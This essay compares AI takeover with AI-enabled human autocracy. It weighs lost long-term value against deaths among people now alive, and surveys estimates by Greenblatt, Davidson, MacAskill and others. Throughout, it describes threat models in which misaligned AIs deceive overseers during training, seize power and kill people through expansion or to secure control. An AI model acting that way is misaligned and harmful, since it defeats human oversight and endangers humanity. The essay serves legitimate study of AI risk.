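# AI takeover and human autocracy compared: the survival of people now alive and the value of the long-term future

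## What is being compared, and by which two measures?

AI takeover and human autocracy are two ways most of humanity could lose its say over the future because of advanced artificial intelligence. In an AI takeover, AI systems seize power in pursuit of aims their developers never intended. In a human autocracy, one person or a small group uses AI to take and hold power over everyone else. Which would be worse depends on whether one measures how much of the value of a very long and very large future each would destroy, or what would happen to people alive today.

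*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) compares the two dangers, both of which come from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is better than humans at virtually every kind of intellectual work. Such a system is misaligned if it pursues aims its developers did not intend. Power and resources help with almost any aim, so a misaligned system that could dominate humanity would usually have a reason to do so. Alignment, which means making AI do what its developers or users want, removes that reason. But it also gives the system's power to whoever directs it, and an operator who wants to use AI to found a dictatorship needs one that follows instructions. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider the argument about power-seeking credible but not established, and they think that with luck we could avoid both catastrophes. They also argue that many current alignment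 techniques plausibly make catastrophic misuse easier. If they are right, work to prevent an AI takeover can increase the risk of human autocracy, so it matters which is worse.

### The two outcomes

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, published by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt defines AI takeover as AIs seizing effectively all the power of civilisations that began on Earth. These AIs go egregiously against their developers' intentions, and no other group of humans controls them. The definition excludes cases in which AIs buy that power or trade with humans for it, provided the AIs largely keep their side of the deals. It also excludes futures in which digital descendants of humans, such as emulated minds, hold an appreciable part of the power.

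This definition doesn't require that anyone die, though Greenblatt expects a great many deaths. The AIs might kill people to win, or as a by-product of covering the planet with industry. They might instead wreck the biosphere and keep the survivors in a shelter. Or they might leave people alive and in reasonable comfort, because they care about humans a little or because someone else gives them a reason to. Fates as bad as death, or worse, are also possible. All the survivors would be disempowered, meaning they would lose any real say over collective decisions.

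The fullest short account of human autocracy is Rose Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration*, a profile published by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. It describes a world in which a handful of people can make all the important decisions about the future. A coup alone would not achieve this, because no single institution, not even the strongest government, makes all of those decisions today. Hadshar describes three processes that could give a small group this much power, probably in combination: seizing institutions with the help of an AI workforce, growing so rich that institutions stop mattering, and undermining other people's ability to see what is going on and organise against it.

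Advanced AI would also make such a regime harder to remove than any dictatorship so far. Strikes and uprisings work because rulers need workers and soldiers, but a ruler with automated factories and an automated army needs neither. AI systems could also go on enforcing a dictator's wishes after the dictator's death.

Human autocracy, like AI takeover, could leave ordinary people dead, politically powerless and badly treated, or politically powerless but comfortable. Unchecked rulers have committed many of the worst atrocities in history, and Hadshar cites the Khmer Rouge, who murdered a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979. But AI might also produce so much wealth that a ruler could make everyone richer than today's richest people at little personal cost. Because either outcome could go well or badly for ordinary people, assuming the worst of one and the best of the other would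 decide the comparison in advance.

The line between AI takeover and human autocracy is not always clear. Someone might build AI systems that are secretly loyal to them. If those systems took over the world on that person's behalf, the result would be a human autocracy, even if the public could hardly tell the difference. If the systems turned against that person partway through, it would be an AI takeover. Hadshar expects many scenarios to involve some of both, and does not find it obvious that either is much worse.

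### The cosmic endowment

Writers who care about the very long term imagine a future far larger than the history of one planet. The cosmic endowment is all the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could eventually reach and use. It is finite because the accelerating expansion of space is carrying distant galaxies out of reach. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that we can never affect anything now more than 16.5 billion light years away, even with a signal travelling at the speed of light. About 20 billion galaxies lie within that limit, containing between 10^21 and 10^23 stars. The entry *Cosmic endowment* on the reference site Arbital puts the number of stars that probes could reach at about 4 × 10^20.

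How much of this a civilisation could settle is uncertain by several orders of magnitude. Reachable distance grows in proportion to speed, and volume with the cube of distance, so craft limited to a tenth of the speed of light could reach only a thousandth as much matter as craft travelling near the speed of light. About 98% of the matter is dark matter or thin gas between the galaxies, and Ord notes that both may be useless. The calculation also depends on the standard model of cosmology. Still, Armstrong and Sandberg argue in *Eternity in six hours* that a civilisation already spread among the stars would find it relatively simple to launch a project to colonise the entire reachable universe.

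### Bostrom's argument from waste

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom explored what this might mean for ethics, beginning with the potential lives lost through delay. He counted only the Virgo Supercluster, our local collection of galaxies, and assumed that it has 10^13 stars, that a civilisation could draw 10^42 computer operations per second from each, and that simulating a human mind takes 10^17. The supercluster could then run about 10^38 minds at a time. If each lives for a century, 10^38 lives are lost per century of delay, or about 10^29 per second. If computers could not house people, a more cautious figure of ten billion biological humans around each star still gives a loss of more than ten trillion potential lives per second.

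Bostrom concluded from this that utilitarians who want the largest total of well-being should put safety far ahead of developing technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, and human choices now might speed up or slow down colonisation by only years or decades, whereas failing to colonise at all would lose everything. He estimated that cutting the risk of that failure by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. Ord's later figures also imply that delay loses little, since the reachable universe shrinks by about one part in five billion each year and takes some 50 million years to lose 1% of its volume.

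Someone can accept this without being a utilitarian. Bostrom allows that the value might lie in friendship, noble character or beauty as well as in happiness. But the argument holds only if a good life should not count for less because many others exist or because it comes later, at least for some significant part of what is valuable.

The paper then considers people who reject this starting point because they hold a person-affecting view. On that view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone, which in practice usually means someone already alive, so lives that never begin are no loss. Bostrom argues that what a utilitarian with this view should think depends on how long people now alive might live.

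If no one now alive will live to see the stars settled, sudden extinction would cut an average of perhaps 40 years from each of about six billion lives (the population when Bostrom was writing), or 240 billion years of life in total. That would be a terrible loss, but Bostrom places it in the same broad range as poverty, hunger and disease. Preventing extinction would then be very important, but it would not override every other priority.

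Suppose there is even a 1% chance that medicine will conquer ageing in time for people now alive to share in the settlement of space. They might live for billions of subjective years, with greatly expanded mental powers. This may not be astronomically good for them, since extra life and capacity could bring diminishing benefits, as extra wealth does for the rich, but Bostrom sees no clear reason why they must. If the benefits don't diminish, existing people have an astronomical stake of their own in the future, which they would lose through extinction or by dying of old age before the technology arrives. A person-affecting utilitarian therefore has to weigh safety against speed, whereas a total utilitarian should always choose safety.

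The same paper therefore contains both measures, and they already lead to different recommendations. It does not compare AI takeover with autocracy, and its main measure, the probability that colonisation eventually happens, would be a poor one for that purpose, because either misaligned AIs or a dictator might colonise the galaxies very efficiently. The comparison would then depend on what they did with the galaxies. Bostrom's definition of existential risk allows for this. It covers annihilation and any outcome that would "permanently and drastically curtail" the potential of intelligent life from Earth, so it could include a takeover that killed nobody.

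### Shares of value and living people

Later writers have tended to express such losses as percentages. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, judges futures against the "best feasible future", roughly the one humanity would get if things went better than in 99.99% of the ways they might go. A future half as good scores 50%. From here on, the value share v is the value of a future divided by the value of a reference future, and the loss is 1 − v. The loss ratio is the loss from AI takeover divided by the loss from human autocracy. The cosmic-value comparison ranks outcomes by the share of the long-term future's potential value that each keeps.

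Shares are useful because we don't know how large the future could be. Bostrom's two estimates of the lives lost per second differ by a factor of 10^16, and nobody knows which is nearer the truth. If the AIs, the autocrat and a free humanity could all reach the same galaxies, the number of galaxies cancels out when their futures are compared as shares. Ord makes a similar point about delay. A year's wait loses three galaxies, but it would be worth it if it improved what civilisation achieved in each remaining galaxy by one part in five billion. However, a share is only as reliable as the judgement about what makes a future valuable, and that judgement can't come from astronomy.

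The living-people comparison ranks the same outcomes by whether people alive today die, how well and how long they live, and whether they keep any say in how the world is run. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) makes a similar distinction between a person-affecting perspective, which considers existing people, and an impersonal one, which considers all the generations that might ever exist. Outer space matters to the living-people comparison only to the extent that people now alive would get some use or satisfaction from it.

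### Severity and priority

An outcome's severity is how bad it would be if it happened. Its priority is how much effort society should put into preventing it, which depends on severity but also on how likely the outcome is, how neglected the problem is, and how tractable it is, meaning how far extra work would reduce it. An outcome half as severe as another but twice as likely carries the same expected loss. 80,000 Hours knows of only a few dozen people working on AI-enabled power concentration, which raises the value of one more person's effort however severe the outcome would be.

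The probability of a takeover is easy to confuse with its severity, meaning how bad it would be if it happened, partly because "scale", the usual word for the size of a problem, often includes probability. When MacAskill compares the scale of failing to survive with that of surviving into a mediocre future, for example, each figure is a probability multiplied by a value. *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, an essay by Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, separates the two. It supposes that a takeover has already happened and asks which kind would be worse. This assumption affects the answer, because the relevant autocrat is someone willing to seize the world, rather than an average person, and the relevant AI is one whose training failed badly enough for it to do the same. What follows is mainly about severity, and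 discusses probability, neglectedness and tractability where a writer's argument depends on them.

The two measures can judge the same outcome very differently. An autocrat might take over the world with AI and then treat everyone kindly. Nobody would go hungry, the police would torture no one, and people now alive would stay healthy for centuries. But the autocrat might care nothing for other galaxies and permanently forbid anyone to settle them. People alive today would lose their political voice but keep almost everything else, so on the living-people comparison this regime is far better than a takeover that kills them. On the cosmic-value comparison, it ranks close to extinction because it wastes nearly the whole endowment.

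## How much of the future's value would each takeover lose?

Suppose that misaligned AIs would achieve 20% of the value that a free humanity would, and that an autocrat would achieve 60%. AI takeover would then lose 80% of the value and human autocracy 40%, so AI takeover would be twice as bad on the cosmic-value comparison. These percentages are invented, and defensible ones are hard to find. The few published figures for AI takeover are guesses, and there seem to be none for human autocracy.

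### The published guesses

In a 2023 online exchange with the AI researcher Matthew Barnett, Ryan Greenblatt guessed that AIs that had taken over would realise 10 to 30% of the value that humans would realise if they kept control, a loss of 70 to 90%. He thought aliens would do better than the AIs, realising 50 to 90%.

Barnett found it bizarre to trust aliens over machines that had learned from human writing. Greenblatt trusted aliens more because they are in roughly our position, so swapping places with them should not trouble us much. If an AI has seized power, he argued, its developers failed to give it the motives they wanted. He pictured systems that developers had trained on an enormous quantity of low-quality text and then selected hard for results, until they tricked their overseers and pursued reward ruthlessly. This was somewhat worse than he expected in the median case. Barnett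 replied that evolution and culture also select for deception, and that what people say they would do as world dictator would often differ from what they would really do.

Greenblatt presented his numbers as tentative. He had low confidence in his answers to several of the moral questions behind them, and had spent perhaps one working day considering how much worse AI takeover is than human control. He guessed that all the people whose judgement he would trust had together spent less than three years of full-time work on that question.

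Barnett put the value of aligned AI at 100% if it was built immediately and 50% if it was built after a hundred years. For misaligned AI, he gave 15% and 25% respectively. He said he had not thought about these figures much. His 15% falls inside Greenblatt's range but can't serve as an independent check on it, because the two men were measuring different things. Barnett said he cared about people who exist now, their relationships and their present values, much of which will be gone in a century, so in his figures even a perfectly aligned AI loses half its value by arriving late. Greenblatt cared about what happens to the resources of the far future, on which a century's delay has almost no effect. Barnett's figures therefore mix the comparison for living people with the comparison for cosmic value.

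The estimated loss also depends on which future is used for comparison. Greenblatt compared AI takeover with human control, whatever humans might do with it. MacAskill compares futures with the best feasible one, and expects a civilisation that survives this century to achieve less than 10% of that future's value, so human control would itself lose more than 90%. If AIs would achieve 10–30% as much value as humans, they would achieve less than 3% of the best feasible future's value. The loss from AI takeover is then more than 97%, rather than 70–90%, even though the estimate of what the AIs would do is the same.

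### Could a misaligned AI's future be worth anything?

Any value share above zero assumes that something the AIs do with the galaxies is worth having. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, examined this assumption in *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?* He thinks it is as accurate to compare AIs to corporations as to children. Many people see AIs as our descendants and feel that we should be happy for them whatever they choose to do, as parents are for their children. On that analogy, AIs might spread through the universe making their own strange kind of art. On the corporate one, they might spread like an automated PepsiCo, maximising something like profit. That outcome could be valuable, but it is hardly obvious. Christiano considers both analogies crude, and the real question a complicated one about AI and morality.

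In April 2024 Barnett took a more favourable view of AI takeover in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*. He argued from total utilitarianism, which counts well-being or satisfied preferences equally whoever has them, so it is no loss in itself if AIs want different things from humans. A civilisation devoted to paperclips might take conscious satisfaction in making them, much as people take satisfaction in luxury watches. Barnett suspected that consciousness arises in any sufficiently sophisticated mind, since it seems to have evolved separately in humans and octopuses, whose last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm. He also doubted that AIs trained largely on human writing would have desires as strange as making paperclips.

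His other argument was that humans would not do especially well by this standard. Few people are total utilitarians, and most would spend new wealth on comfort for themselves and their families. The number of conscious beings in such an economy would depend mainly on whether conscious AIs did the work more efficiently than unconscious ones, which would be much the same whoever was in charge. Barnett concluded that, for a total utilitarian, aligning AI could be good or bad, with no strong reason to expect either. He gave no number, but his conclusion implies a value share of around 1 for AI takeover.

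A critic in the discussion of *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* replied that almost all moral value will come from people who deliberately try to create it, and very little from ordinary economic activity. The critic expected some humans and AIs to reflect over time on what they want, with advice from far more intelligent minds. A computer devoted to producing good experiences could hold vastly more of them than one that produces a few while running a factory. If so, it matters a great deal that we know some humans want such a future but don't know what a misaligned AI would want.

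If deliberate effort can make that much difference, Barnett's argument about economic by-products is much weaker. His observation that few people would make the effort still holds, and it affects the estimate for human autocracy at least as much as the estimate for AI takeover.

### Why human extinction barely changes the figure

An AI takeover would lose almost the same share of the future's value whether or not the AIs killed everyone. An asteroid that wiped out complex life could leave the galaxies empty, the kind of loss Bostrom had in mind when he wrote about astronomical waste, but misaligned AIs would more likely build a civilisation of their own.

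MacAskill argued in May 2026 that in essentially every case where AI disempowers humanity, AI still goes on to settle the stars. In his view, AI safety is therefore about who guides the future, since there will almost certainly be one. He thought there was a less than 1% chance that an event before 2100 would prevent life from Earth from ever spreading to the stars. Even if a pandemic killed every human, he thought another species capable of technology would probably evolve while the Earth remained habitable. He put the chance of an event before 2100 that meaningfully affects the long-term value of civilisation at more than 50%. The chance is lower for events whose effects we could predict, but he didn't think it was low enough to change the conclusion.

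One reply questioned whether the first of these numbers allowed for mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules) or for inventions over the next 75 years that make the world easier to destroy. But such dangers hardly affect the comparison between AI takeover and human autocracy, since each would leave someone in charge of an advanced technological civilisation.

The survivors' own lives add very little value because they need so few resources. Greenblatt thought that a trillionth of all future resources would easily be enough to let every human live for as long as they wanted. If the survivors used that trillionth perfectly and the AIs wasted everything else, v would be 0.000000000001. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* therefore counts a future of almost no value as an existential catastrophe, even if the AI that creates it conserves humans as we conserve giant pandas.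 Survival could still be a sign of a more valuable future, because AIs that spared people out of some concern for them might also make better use of the rest of the universe.

### The missing figure for human autocracy

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, a January 2026 research note by Mia Taylor and MacAskill, comes closest to giving a value share for human autocracy. They asked how good the future would be without an AI takeover, depending on when AI fully automates AI research. They assumed that nearly all the expected value lies in the chance of a near-best future, and that such a future is very unlikely if fewer than 20 people end up controlling approximately all the world's resources. Each author then estimated the chance of avoiding that and several other failures. The figures below are for automation by the end of 2035, and each probability assumes success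 in the rows above it.

| Condition for a near-best future | Taylor | MacAskill |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people do not gain control | 80% | 86.5% |
| No other global catastrophe occurs | 96% | 97% |
| People with good enough values have power | 65% | 19.5% |
| Moral reflection and bargaining do not fail | 55% | 41.6% |
| Value of the future (the four multiplied) | 0.27 | 0.068 |

A footnote in another version of the note, Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, sets the scale at 1 for the best achievable future and 0 for the future after an AI takeover. The calculation counts only near-best futures, so rule by fewer than 20 people also scores about 0, which makes the two outcomes equally bad on this scale.

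AI takeover scores 0 because Taylor and MacAskill chose to start the scale there. Autocracy scores about 0 because of simplifying assumptions that they say are too strong. An autocrat who achieved 40% of the best possible future would get no credit for it in this calculation. The equal scores therefore shouldn't be treated as a finding.

The table is more useful for estimating the value of the future an autocracy would replace. Dividing each total by the figure in the first row gives the expected value of a future that avoids both AI takeover and rule by a tiny group, which is about 0.34 for Taylor and 0.08 for MacAskill. So even an autocracy that created nothing of value would, on average, lose about a third of the best achievable value by Taylor's estimates and a twelfth by MacAskill's. The rest would probably be lost without an autocracy too, mostly because the people in power had the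 wrong values or failed to improve them.

Suppose that one person in ten would use the galaxies well. If a free society divided them equally, a tenth of them would be used well. An autocrat chosen at random would have a one in ten chance of using all of them well, so the expected value is the same. Autocracy does worse on average only if something else is different, and Forethought gives three reasons to think so. Seizing power probably selects for amoral or malevolent people. Concentrated power restricts the open argument through which moral views might improve. It also removes opportunities for trade between people with different values, because an autocrat has nobody to trade with. In a free society, those who wanted to fill distant galaxies with good lives might get them in exchange for little from people who cared only about conditions nearer home.

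There is an objection to each of these reasons. Taking over the world with AI might require less political manoeuvring, less appetite for dominating people and more technical foresight than past coups did, so it might select for a different kind of person. AI systems built to persuade could ruin honest argument in a free society too. And an autocrat who worried about being morally mistaken could use AI to create new ways of making moral progress. These objections weaken the case against an autocrat, but they don't show that an autocrat would do as well as a free society. Concentrated power probably lowers v, by an unknown amount.

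### Davidson's case that an autocrat might be worse

Tom Davidson compared takeover by a human autocrat with takeover by misaligned AIs in rough notes that he posted on 10 January 2025 and later revised for Forethought. He leaned towards thinking that AI takeover would be less bad, but did not estimate what share of the future's value each would lose.

He began with the AI models of the time, which seemed to him more patient, honest and selfless than most people. He thought their training explained why. Evolution often rewarded humans for selfishness and cruelty, as does ordinary life, while developers try to reward AIs only for good conduct. Developers can also monitor AIs' actions, and even their thoughts, far more closely than a society can monitor its members. One reply cited experiments in which GPT-3.5, now a very old model, cooperated about 65% of the time in a prisoner's dilemma,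 compared with 37% for humans. But in a repeated version of the game, GPT-4 never cooperated again after a single betrayal, and none of the models had anything real to gain or lose.

A more serious objection is that a sufficiently capable AI, whatever its aims, would behave well during training to earn reward until it had a chance to seize power. Its good behaviour would then reveal little about its aims. How much we should infer about present models' aims from their behaviour depends on how far they have already learned to act this way.

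Davidson had his own doubt about the training, because he expected future models to learn mostly from automated tasks such as programming, with only a small part of their training aimed at making them helpful, honest and harmless. Reinforcement learning on such tasks, which strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, might give them a drive to make constant progress, use resources efficiently and avoid falling behind schedule. AIs with those drives could waste large parts of the future, though he still expected them to create a great deal that humans would value.

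Davidson expected AIs to pursue goals humans could recognise, because humans and AIs both learn the concepts into which the world naturally divides. Critics thought this too hopeful. A system can learn human concepts and still pursue the wrong goal through goal misgeneralisation, in which it learns a goal that produces the right behaviour in training but differs from what its developers intended. In a well-known example, a system meant to identify tumours learned to identify rulers. One critic expected the mistaken goals of more complex systems to be harder to express in human terms. Another thought Davidson's argument would hold if developers trained AIs only to imitate text, with a little human feedback, but expected heavier reinforcement learning to make AI takeover both more likely and worse.

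#### What a takeover would reveal about whoever seized power

Usurpers, human or AI, are not typical of their kind. Davidson first considered the spread of possible values. We know roughly how much people vary in kindness, but much less about the values of future AIs, so an estimate of AI values could have a higher average and a much wider range. Suppose, with invented numbers, that human values follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, that AI values follow one with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 3, and that any human or AI scoring below −1 seizes power. The average AI usurper would then have worse values than the average human usurper (about −2.8 compared with −1.5), even though AIs in general would have better values than humans.

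Davidson then questioned the idea of a cut-off based on values. He argued that whether someone seizes power depends mostly on how much they respect the law and other people's freedom, and only partly on their long-term aims. An AI takeover would be strong evidence that developers had failed to make the AI corrigible (willing to accept human correction), but only moderate evidence that they had failed to give it good values. In the example above, the average AI usurper would still score 1 if corrigibility and values were unrelated.

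This makes the starting average crucial. Someone who expects training to give highly capable AIs more or less random aims would start with a very low average and learn nothing new from a takeover. One reader drew a different lesson from the same kind of reasoning, arguing that alignment work makes a difference mainly when developers only just succeed or only just fail, and that AIs that only just failed to be aligned are more likely to keep some human values.

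Seizing power probably selects for people with bad traits. Davidson expected a person who seized the world to be self-obsessed and to have "dark triad" traits (narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy). He also pointed out that such people often mistreat others as a means to an end. A ruler with secure power and almost unlimited wealth would have less reason to do so.

That reassurance doesn't cover rulers who want other people to suffer. Davidson thought humans more likely than AIs to act from sadism or revenge, since an AI with alien aims would have no such motive and developers will try not to train it to have one. An empty universe has a value of 0, so if a ruler creates more suffering than happiness, v is negative and the loss exceeds 100%. Even a small chance of a ruler who spread cruelty across many galaxies could therefore lower the average v for human autocracy considerably.

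Davidson also gave great weight to competence. AIs able to take over the world would have to be extremely capable, so he expected them to avoid disastrous mistakes, such as mishandling threats from other powerful actors or releasing a technology that could destroy civilisation. But he acknowledged that an autocrat who followed AI advice could handle these dangers equally well. Autocrats who took power by using advanced AI would have access to such advice, so the argument counts only against those who would ignore it.

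Several readers were unconvinced by the essay's conclusion, and one thought its arguments, on balance, favoured human takeover. Davidson did not treat the matter as settled. In the AXRP podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), he ranked AI-enabled coups "maybe second" in importance behind AI takeover, and put them ahead only after accounting for how few people work on them. Importance here includes probability, so the ranking is compatible with his essay. Discussing a scenario in which misaligned AIs displace a president who had staged a coup, he said that which of the two someone prefers depends on philosophical considerations.

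#### Second chances and distant galaxies

Another objection to Davidson was that an AI takeover is much more likely than a human takeover to kill everyone, because hardly any humans want humanity to die out. People living under even a terrible regime might one day change it, whereas extinction is irreversible. A defender of Davidson's conclusion replied that every past conqueror, including Hitler, needed other people's support, but a ruler who could replace everyone with AIs might kill more than 95% of humanity.

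Human survival gives the long-term future a second chance only if the survivors could regain some control. They might under an autocrat, because rulers can change their minds or die and leave power to someone kinder. But advanced AI could keep a ruler alive indefinitely or enforce the ruler's wishes after death. So autocracy's advantage over extinction depends on how permanent the regime is, and a permanent regime would lose most of that advantage.

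An autocrat might also have no strong wishes about most of the universe. One reader argued that power-seeking people care intensely about their surroundings but rarely about other galaxies. Life might then be bad near the ruler's court and quite good everywhere else, which would give autocracy a high value share. Another reader replied that someone determined to keep power would have no reason to let free people settle distant galaxies. On this view, the ruler would do better to send out self-replicating probes that turned all reachable matter into energy stores for the ruler's own use. Nearly all the endowment would then go towards prolonging one person's life, and v would be close to zero.

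## How many living people would die in an AI takeover?

The most detailed published estimate of how many people an AI takeover would kill is in Greenblatt's 2025 notes for Redwood Research. He guessed that a takeover would kill about half of all living people on average and have about a 25% chance of causing human extinction. Some other writers expect it to kill almost everyone, and others expect it to kill hardly anyone. These figures are all guesses about AIs that nobody has built yet. Greenblatt called his notes "pretty low-effort" and doubted that moderate disagreements about the numbers should change what anyone does.

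### Greenblatt's estimate

Greenblatt defines death broadly. He would count people as dead if an AI rewired their brains to make them approve of it, or changed their desires so much that they became very different people. He would also count people as dead if the AI scanned their brains and ran them as computer programs without their consent, unless they would be fine with this on reflection. People who chose such "uploading" would count as alive. Extinction means that the takeover leaves every human dead, in this broad sense, within 300 years, though he pictures most of the deaths in the first few years.

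Greenblatt considers three causes of death, and the largest is industrial expansion. AIs that held all the power might build so much industry that they boiled the oceans, or they might take the biosphere apart for energy and materials. He thinks this would kill everyone unless the AIs had some reason to prevent it.

But the AIs could prevent these deaths while giving up very little. They could expand at full speed until they had enough industry to build shelters, then pause while they moved people in. Greenblatt thinks that keeping people alive would probably delay them by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. By Ord's figure for how fast the reachable universe is shrinking, a month's delay would lose the AIs only about one part in 60 billion of it. They would lose more by keeping the Earth itself in good condition, though probably still less than a billionth of the reachable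 universe.

If keeping humans alive takes so few resources, even a slight wish to do so might be enough. The AIs might have such a wish themselves, or they might spare us because aliens they met later could reward them for it. Greenblatt also includes acausal trade, in which parties who can never communicate each do what the other wants because they predict that the other will do the same. He thought kindness and trade were each more likely than not to provide a motive, and that trade was the more important. Overall, he put the chance of at least a small motivation at 85%.

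A small motivation could still fail to save people. An impatient AI might mind a month's delay far more than the resulting loss of galaxies would justify. AIs racing one another for resources might be unable to slow down without losing their share. Or an AI might mildly want to save people but never act on it, as human organisations tend to neglect things they care about only a little, even when those things would take few resources. Greenblatt put the chance of some such failure at 20%. The chance that a small motivation exists and is enough is then 0.85 × 0.80, or about 70%.

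He then made two small adjustments. First, there is perhaps a 30% chance that the AIs care a good deal (he puts the level above one part in a thousand), which would probably overcome most of the obstacles, so he lowered the chance of failure from 20% to about 15%. This raises the 70% slightly. Second, some AIs might not want to expand quickly at all. He ended up with a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

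The takeover itself could also kill people. AIs might release a pandemic to win, or kill most of humanity afterwards to protect their position, and failed takeover attempts might be deadly too. Greenblatt expects weaker AIs to kill more people, because they would be less sure of winning otherwise. On the other hand, AIs might need human allies for a while. He guesses that, if expansion doesn't cause extinction, the takeover would kill 25% of people on average and have a 5% chance of killing everyone.

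Several readers thought this estimate was too low. One argued that human coups are a poor guide, because their leaders want people to rule over and AIs would not. Greenblatt replied that coups are surprisingly bloodless even though a ruler who lives off mineral wealth needs very few citizens, and that avoiding bloodshed is often the best way to win. Another reader feared that an AI could take over most easily by starting a nuclear war. Greenblatt expected even a large nuclear war to kill less than a quarter of humanity.

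The remaining cause is that an AI might actively want to kill people or change them beyond recognition. Humans feature heavily in AI training, so an AI might develop strange preferences about them. Greenblatt thought this unlikely, because an AI that reflected on its aims would probably settle on something less specific than the condition of the humans now alive.

| Cause | Chance that everyone dies | Other deaths |
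|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | A further 10% chance that a large share die |
| The takeover itself | 5%, if expansion does not cause extinction | 25% of people die on average, counting the cases of extinction |
| A wish to kill or alter people | 4% | A further 4% chance that many die |
| All causes together | About 25% | About 35% of people die on average in the other 75% of cases |

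The total is therefore 25% from extinction plus about 26% (35% of the remaining 75%), or roughly half. Greenblatt reached the 35% by judgement, pooling the deaths from all three causes, and did not calculate it separately.

The result depends heavily on the 85% chance that AIs would have at least a slight reason to keep us alive. One reader who accepted the general form of the argument put that chance at no more than 10 to 15%. If we use 12.5% and keep the 20% chance that such a reason fails to save people, it saves them in only 10% of takeovers. Industrial expansion alone would then kill most of humanity in nearly all the rest.

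### Why some expect nearly everyone to die

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute state their conclusion in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book's online *Resources for Chapter 5* stresses that an AI could nearly always find a more efficient way to get what it wanted than using humans, and that it probably wouldn't care about us even slightly.

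In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Soares argued that a completely indifferent superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, would have several reasons to destroy us. It could use the energy stored in living things. If it enclosed the Sun to capture all its light, the Earth would freeze. And people who had built one superintelligence might build another that could become a rival, so killing them would be easier than guarding against them forever. On the *Clearer Thinking* podcast in 2025, he said that if AIs don't care about us and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect".

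Yudkowsky (2024) argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* that AIs would not spare the Earth merely because they easily could. He was answering the common objection that the solar system is large enough for AIs to leave the Earth alone. The Earth intercepts about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77, and Arnault will not send you $77 merely because he can afford it. We also couldn't count on trading our work for the sunlight, because a superintelligence could probably use the same light to produce something it valued more.

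Greenblatt agrees that even if keeping humans alive takes few resources, that won't help them if the AIs don't care and nobody gives the AIs a reason to. The dispute is about how likely the AIs are to have such a reason, and whether a slight one would be enough.

In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, also in the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI would have to care about us in exactly the right way, because preferences affect one another. People who want to protect nature might still remove the parasites that eat animals alive, and an AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably want to edit them first. Soares repeated the point in response to Greenblatt's notes, adding that if an AI had some weak preference about humans, keeping existing people was unlikely to be the best way to satisfy it. Greenblatt already counts people as dead if an AI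 edits them drastically against their will, so if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, his 85% is much too high.

Another critic questioned whether an AI that cared slightly about humans would give up a small share of its resources for them. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of their fruit budget on apples. An AI that chose this way would never give up a galaxy to preserve the Earth if it could do something it liked better with that galaxy, however many others it had.

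A commenter on Greenblatt's notes gave an example of an AI that would slow its expansion to spare us. It counts each human it kills as a loss of 1 and each star it gets to use as a gain of 1,000, so killing eight billion people would be as bad, by its standards, as losing eight million stars. But if the reachable universe contains 10^21 stars, the low end of Ord's range, a year's delay loses about 200 billion of them, and this AI would wait only about 20 minutes to save humanity.

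Greenblatt replied that he meant a different kind of caring, in which an AI would give up a billionth of its resources however rich it was. He accepted that an AI concerned only with how matter ends up arranged would not do this. But he pointed out that humans often have other motives, and that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. He thought AIs were reasonably likely to acquire some respect for beings who already exist, even if developers worked on alignment only as far as was commercially useful. His critics thought he was generalising from humans alone.

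Neither side has much direct evidence. Current AI models often behave considerately, but, as with Davidson's argument about their good character, this may reveal little about how an AI able to seize power would behave. *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly "nice"?* (2024) aimed to advance this debate, which its author felt was partly unresolved, and the exchanges over Greenblatt's notes a year later covered much of the same ground.

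### Why others expect more people to survive

Much of the case for survival comes from Paul Christiano's 2023 reply to Soares. Christiano thought an AI takeover was reasonably likely to kill billions of people, but put the probability at "more like a 50% than a 99% chance". He argued that AIs might spare humans because killing them would provide little benefit, which he estimated at between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. A trillionth of humanity's yearly income is about $100, and Christiano thought most societies would pay more than this for things they barely care about, such as treating fictional characters well or respecting gods they were fairly sure did not exist.

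Christiano was more worried about wars between AIs. AIs as a group would lose almost nothing by slowing down for a few days, but a single AI at war might lose everything to its rivals if it slowed down, so it might take whatever it needed from humans. Soares did not expect long fights over resources, because he thought a single AI could more easily gain a decisive advantage. That would remove Christiano's main reason for expecting deaths, but Soares still expected the winner to kill everyone.

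Another participant in the same discussion first guessed that a takeover had a 50% chance of killing more than 99% of people, with complete extinction in two-thirds of those cases. The participant later thought this too pessimistic, and suggested a 40% chance that more than half of humanity would die and a 20% chance that more than 99% would.

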